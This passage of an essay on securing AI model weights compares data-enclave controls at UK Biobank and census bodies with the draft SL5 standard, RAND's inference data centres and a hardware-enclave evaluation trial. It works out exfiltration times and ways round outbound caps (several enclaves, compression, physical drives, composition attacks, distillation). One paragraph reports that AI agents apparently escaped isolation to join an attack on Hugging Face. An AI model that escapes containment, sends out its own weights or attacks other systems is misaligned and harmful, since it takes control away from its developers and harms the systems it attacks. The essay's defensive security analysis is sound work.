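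UK Biobank's *When will the UKB-RAP re-open?* says that under the new rules, nothing can leave except through the checking system. It also mentions similar controls on uploads from untrusted sources. Uploads are a risk because a user could bring in software that disguises records, or a list of names to match against them.

The September date slipped. The Chinese news outlet Caixin reported in November that Collins had announced on 22 October that an independent security firm had confirmed the platform met its security requirements, but UK Biobank was still waiting for approval from the government and the bodies that supply health data. The University of Manchester's *UoM UK Biobank Users Dec meeting* (2026), a notice for an event on 16 December, describes the dataset as reopening and lists a discussion of what researchers can take off the platform, but gives no date for the manual check.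 More than seven months after the listings came to light, the automated check was still due in early 2027.

### Limiting volume instead

Inspecting content would be much less useful for weights. A slice of a weight file is a long list of numbers, and so are many of the results an evaluator might legitimately want, such as a model's activations. A thief could also encrypt the slice so that automatic comparison with the original would not detect it.

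The draft *SL5 Standard for AI Security* therefore relies on an outbound cap, a hardware-enforced limit on how much data can leave a weight enclave in a given time. The cap is meant to hold even if a thief gets past every other defence and nobody notices. If S is the size of the file and R is the cap, the shortest time in which anyone could send the whole file out is

T = S / R

The draft leaves R to each developer, which should base it on the size of the model and the attackers it expects. Suppose a developer chooses 1 gigabyte a day. That is about 93 kilobits per second, somewhat faster than a dial-up modem of the 1990s. A model with a trillion weights, at one byte each, takes up 1 terabyte, or 1,000 gigabytes, so stealing it would take

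1,000 GB / 1 GB per day = 1,000 days

By comparison, 500,000 records of 100 bytes each total 50 megabytes. At 1 gigabyte a day, copying them out would take 72 minutes.

A thief with control of the enclave's computers could first shrink the model by storing each weight in half a byte. The file would then be 500 gigabytes and the theft would take 500 days. The leaked Mistral model had been compressed in a similar way and still worked well, so a developer should base the cap on the size of the smallest usable version of the model.

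| File | Size | Time to leave at 1 GB a day |
|---|---|---|
| One record | 100 bytes | Less than a hundredth of a second |
| 500,000 records | 50 MB | 72 minutes |
| Model with 8 billion weights, at half a byte each | 4 GB | 4 days |
| Model with a trillion weights, at half a byte each | 500 GB | 500 days |
| Model with a trillion weights, at one byte each | 1 TB | 1,000 days |

Both times for the large model are well beyond the seven months or so for which a model stolen on its release day might stay ahead of free ones. To make the theft of the 500-gigabyte version last longer than seven months, or about 213 days, the developer would need a cap below

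500 GB / 213 days ≈ 2.3 GB per day

A model with a dangerous ability that open developers had agreed to withhold would need a much lower cap on how much data can leave, because a stolen copy could stay valuable for years.

No reasonable cap can protect a table of records in this way. To make the theft of 50 megabytes take 1,000 days, a statistical office would have to limit its researchers to a combined 50 kilobytes a day. That limit would obstruct ordinary research and still let 500 records out every day.

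Genomes are a partial exception. UK Biobank has never let researchers download whole-genome data, originally because the files were impractically large. A cap on outgoing data would make stealing the entire collection too slow to be practical. But a single letter of DNA can show that someone carries a variant that causes a serious disease, so a thief could do harm with a tiny extract.

The 1,000-day estimate also holds only if the thief can take data from just one enclave. The draft allows a developer to run several weight enclaves in different buildings. If ten of them held the same model, each with its own cap of 1 gigabyte a day, a thief who had broken into all ten could take a tenth of the file from each and finish in 100 days, or 50 for the compact version. Developers should therefore limit the total data leaving all the enclaves that hold the same model.

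Someone could also carry the weights out by hand. The draft requires developers to use encrypted physical media to move anything too large for the cap, and one portable drive can hold an entire model. Encryption protects the contents if a courier loses the drive, but not if a thief also has the key. The two-person rule for operations on weights is especially important here, because a dishonest custodian with a drive could avoid the cap completely.

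### What an evaluator could take through the cap

A cap of 1 gigabyte a day is ample for tests that use only questions and answers. If a token is about four bytes of text, 10,000 answers of 500 tokens come to 20 megabytes, or 2% of the daily allowance.

The cap is much more restrictive for an evaluator who studies the model's internals. If the model has 100 layers, and each produces 10,000 two-byte activations per token, then each token produces 2 megabytes of activations. The cap would let out the activations for only 500 tokens a day, or about a page of text.

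The evaluator would have to do the analysis inside the enclave. In the test for political pandering, the classifier that guesses a user's politics from one layer's activations could consist of about 10,000 numbers, or 20 kilobytes, and could leave in two seconds. The draft recommends that developers place systems that need a lot of data inside the enclave and combine results before sending them out. It also suggests removing the model's intermediate reasoning from its answers.

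An evaluator who works inside the enclave and takes out only the results loses little, provided that the enclave has enough spare computing power. Economists already work this way in data enclaves, where they might analyse thousands of records and take away one coefficient.

### Where the cap fails

The cap works only if the model is much larger than the outputs people need from it. The draft states this assumption and requires other controls where it doesn't hold. Someone could steal a model with 8 billion weights in four days.

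The assumption also fails for a popular commercial service. If 100 million people each received 1,000 tokens a day, the service would send out 400 gigabytes of text daily. A cap that allowed this much traffic would also allow the theft of a one-terabyte model in two and a half days. The draft's isolated network avoids this problem because it is meant for developing models and using them inside the company. A developer that sells access to the same model from other data centres would need a different defence for those copies.

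Distillation gets around the cap because it needs only a model's answers, not its weights. In *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks*, Anthropic (2026) accused the Chinese developers DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax of distilling Claude through more than 16 million exchanges from about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. By September 2026 the US government had issued an advisory about distillation.

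If each answer in those exchanges was 1,000 tokens long, or about 4 kilobytes, the full set would come to 64 gigabytes. At 1 gigabyte a day, it would take 64 days to leave, compared with 1,000 days for the terabyte of weights. Compressing the text to a third of its size would reduce this to three weeks. The smallest campaign, DeepSeek's, had about 150,000 exchanges, which would take 15 hours to leave uncompressed.

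Anthropic competes with the companies it accused, and a count of exchanges doesn't show how much ability those companies gained. Distillation also gives the thief an imitation that is usually weaker than the original. Distillation is still a serious gap in the cap's protection, which is why the draft lists a model's outputs among the assets to protect.

A developer could borrow the data enclave's practice of releasing only totals and averages. An evaluator could read as many of the model's answers as she liked in a secure room, but take away only the scores and a few examples. A score of 73% on a test is almost useless for training a rival model. The restriction protects answers better than it protects research records, because a researcher can remember a single damaging diagnosis, while training a model takes more answers than anyone could memorise.

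Some outputs are dangerous even when small. If an evaluator asks a model to find flaws in hospital software, a working attack might take up only a few kilobytes. A reviewer therefore has to inspect the content of such results, as in a data enclave, but would look for attack code or laboratory instructions instead of table cells that describe one person.

The cap doesn't protect research insights either, because one person can memorise many of them, as RAND's experts pointed out. An evaluator who studies a model's internals will probably learn how its developer designed it and can explain the main ideas to a rival, so protecting those ideas depends more on the evaluator's honesty than on network limits.

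Unlike a dataset, a model can also act against its own containment. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, by the evaluator METR (2026), found that about 700 supposedly isolated OpenAI agents had joined an attack on the model-sharing site Hugging Face in July 2026. The draft SL5 standard treats a misaligned model as a kind of insider. It says many of its defences against states should also work against such a model, but it doesn't yet include measures designed specifically for this threat. A cap on outgoing data would slow a model that tried to send out its own weights, but it would do much less against a model that attacked another computer, because the necessary commands are short.

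### Inside a weight enclave

A weight enclave is a small, strict zone within a larger isolated network. The larger network, where staff develop models and run experiments, has no connection to the internet. The enclaves inside it hold the protected weights and the few systems that need direct access to them, such as those for training, inference, fine-tuning and interpretability.

Only software that the developer has tested and cryptographically signed can run in a weight enclave, and the draft bans interactive coding there. An evaluator therefore couldn't try one analysis, look at the result and immediately try another, as an economist in a data enclave can. The evaluator would have to write the program elsewhere, perhaps using a mock model as Casper and colleagues suggest, then submit it and wait for approval.

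This rule closes the route taken by the sellers of UK Biobank data, who used the platform's own tools to disguise participants' records as results. But it could make some evaluations very slow, because interpretability research involves much trial and error. If a project needed 50 rounds and each approval took two working days, the evaluator would spend 100 working days, or nearly five months, waiting. By then, free models could have matched much of what the evaluator was trying to study. A developer that wants serious outside scrutiny needs to approve programs within hours, or approve a flexible set of tools once and let evaluators combine them.

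Flexible tools bring back a problem familiar to statistical offices, where two tables that are harmless separately can together disclose somebody's salary. The draft warns of "composition attacks", in which someone combines individually authorised operations to extract data, and notes that current AI chips have no mechanism to prevent them. It mentions two possible remedies. One is Ascend-CC, a research design in which the chip's built-in software verifies the order of tasks as well as the tasks themselves. The other is to allow only larger blocks of operations that the developer has checked for leaks, alone and in combination. With a cap on outgoing data, a composition attack on the weights would still be slow.

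The physical rooms follow US government rules for handling intelligence secrets. They are shielded against radio signals and generally have no windows. People enter through two interlocking doors so that nobody can slip in behind them. Phones, cameras and wireless devices stay outside.

Banning cameras does more to protect records than it does to protect weights. One photograph of a screen could capture 50 patients' diagnoses. If a screen showed 5,000 bytes of a weight file, a thief would need 200 million photographs to copy a terabyte. Yet data enclaves increasingly let researchers log in remotely, where nobody can stop them from photographing the screen. A supervised room therefore protects a very sensitive dataset better than any remote platform can.

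Strict rooms still matter for weights because of the encryption keys. A key may be only 32 bytes long, and a thief who already has an encrypted copy of the model needs only the key to unlock it. Keys are as small as research records and just as easy to leak, so a developer can't rely on a cap on outgoing data to protect them. The draft requires AI chips to store keys in a separate secure component that the rest of the machine can't read.

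### RAND's design for inference data centres

RAND's *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* (2026) proposes a building with stricter security that would run finished models but not train them, and is meant to withstand the most capable states. The design divides the system into compartments so that an intruder in one can't easily reach the others. It connects them to the outside through data diodes, devices that physically let data travel in only one direction. For the most critical components, engineers would use formal methods to prove mathematically that each one meets its specification.

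A data diode on the line that carries questions in can stop anyone from sending weights out over it. The answers still have to leave by another route, so a diode alone doesn't replace a cap on how much data leaves or protect against distillation.

RAND acknowledges that limited connections, fixed software and restricted physical access make the design unsuitable for general use. It recommends these data centres for national security, emergency response and pilot projects. Fixed software would particularly hinder outside evaluators. They could query the model, but fine-tuning it or trying a new way of reading its activations would require software that the builders had not planned for.

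RAND also believes that developers could build such a data centre today with proven technology, whereas the SL5 task force is aiming for 2028 or 2029. These estimates are compatible because a building that only runs a finished model is much simpler than a network where hundreds of people train new ones. But RAND's next step is detailed design and prototyping, so its confidence rests on the track record of the individual components, and nobody has yet shown that the whole design works.

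A developer could use both types of building. Evaluators could do most of their work on a copy in a weight enclave before the model's release, and a government that needed the model for sensitive work could run another copy in a centre like RAND's. But each additional copy would need the same protection, because a thief would choose the weakest site.

### Hardware enclaves and the trial with GPT-2

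Secure rooms protect a file from visitors and intruders, but the people who run the computers can still read it. A hardware enclave is meant to protect data from them too. It works in four steps:

1. The processor sets aside a region of encrypted memory that the machine's operator can't read.
2. It calculates a digital fingerprint of the code in that region and signs it with a key that the manufacturer built into the chip.
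3. The owner of the weights checks the signature and the fingerprint, then sends the key that unlocks the weights.
4. The approved code runs and sends out only the results it was written to produce.

The trial by OpenMined, Anthropic and the UK AI Safety Institute tested this arrangement, which was meant to keep the model's weights hidden from the institute and the test questions hidden from Anthropic. *Enabling External Scrutiny of AI Systems with Privacy-Enhancing Technologies* explains that Anthropic supplied the model, while the institute supplied biology questions and the code to put them to the model. Anthropic could read the code, and both sides had to approve it. The enclave then issued certificates proving that nothing else had run. Once the files were in place, the evaluation took under two hours.

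Hiding the test questions is useful because a developer that knew them could train its model to do well on them. A government may also have questions about biological weapons that it doesn't want to share with a company. Data enclaves have less need to hide the economist's program, since a statistical office gains little from seeing it in advance.

The trial used public stand-ins for both secrets. The model was GPT-2, which OpenAI released in 2019 and whose largest version has 1.5 billion weights, and the questions came from a public dataset. The trial therefore showed that the two organisations could agree on a procedure and that the software could enforce it. It left several harder questions open:

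- **Size:** A model with a trillion weights is more than 600 times larger than GPT-2 and has to run on several chips at once, all of which need protection, along with the connections between them.
- **Attack:** Nobody had a reason to steal a model and a dataset that anyone could download, so the trial says little about whether the enclave would withstand a determined thief.
- **Depth:** The institute only put questions to the model. It did not examine activations or fine-tune the model, which is what evaluators want white-box access for.
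- **Identity:** A developer could submit a different model from the one it sells. OpenMined has proposed ways to detect this for future versions.

According to the same article, the largest models would require significant engineering work, but the basic research problems are solved. This seems too optimistic for frontier models facing hostile states. The draft SL5 standard describes important gaps in the chips themselves. For example, Nvidia's Blackwell chips rely on a protected area in the computer's main processor to isolate their memory and verify their code, so a flaw in that processor could expose the model.

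A hardware enclave also can't verify that approved code is harmless. If UK Biobank had approved a program that printed participants' records, the enclave would have certified that that program ran, and would have released the records. Somebody still has to check the program beforehand or the results afterwards.

OpenMined used a simpler arrangement, without a hardware enclave, for research on the French video platform Dailymotion. Dailymotion gave outside researchers mock data for writing their analysis code, then reviewed the code and ran it on the real data. The researchers found that the platform's algorithms did not disproportionately promote highly suggestive videos. This method closely resembles the Census Bureau's use of synthetic data, and a developer could adapt it for tests of model weights. However, in all of OpenMined's projects up to that point, the owner could refuse any question.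 The technology would not stop a developer with the same power from blocking an evaluation that might embarrass it.

The most serious weakness is physical. According to the draft SL5 standard, the makers of commercial AI chips do not design them to resist physical attacks. Chips have to decrypt data to calculate with it, so someone who opens the machine and probes its components may be able to read the weights or steal a key. A manufacturer can reasonably ignore this risk for a bank that rents servers in a guarded data centre, but a state agency after the weights might bribe a technician to get inside the same building.

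Physical access also determines which side has to trust the other. If the developer keeps the machine, its staff could attack the hardware to read a government's secret questions. If the government keeps it, the developer has to worry that its weights will be stolen. The two sides could put the machine in a neutral building with guards from both, but then they would be relying on a secure room again. The draft calls for chips that detect tampering and can erase their secrets in response, and for developers to start working with manufacturers early, because such features take years to develop.
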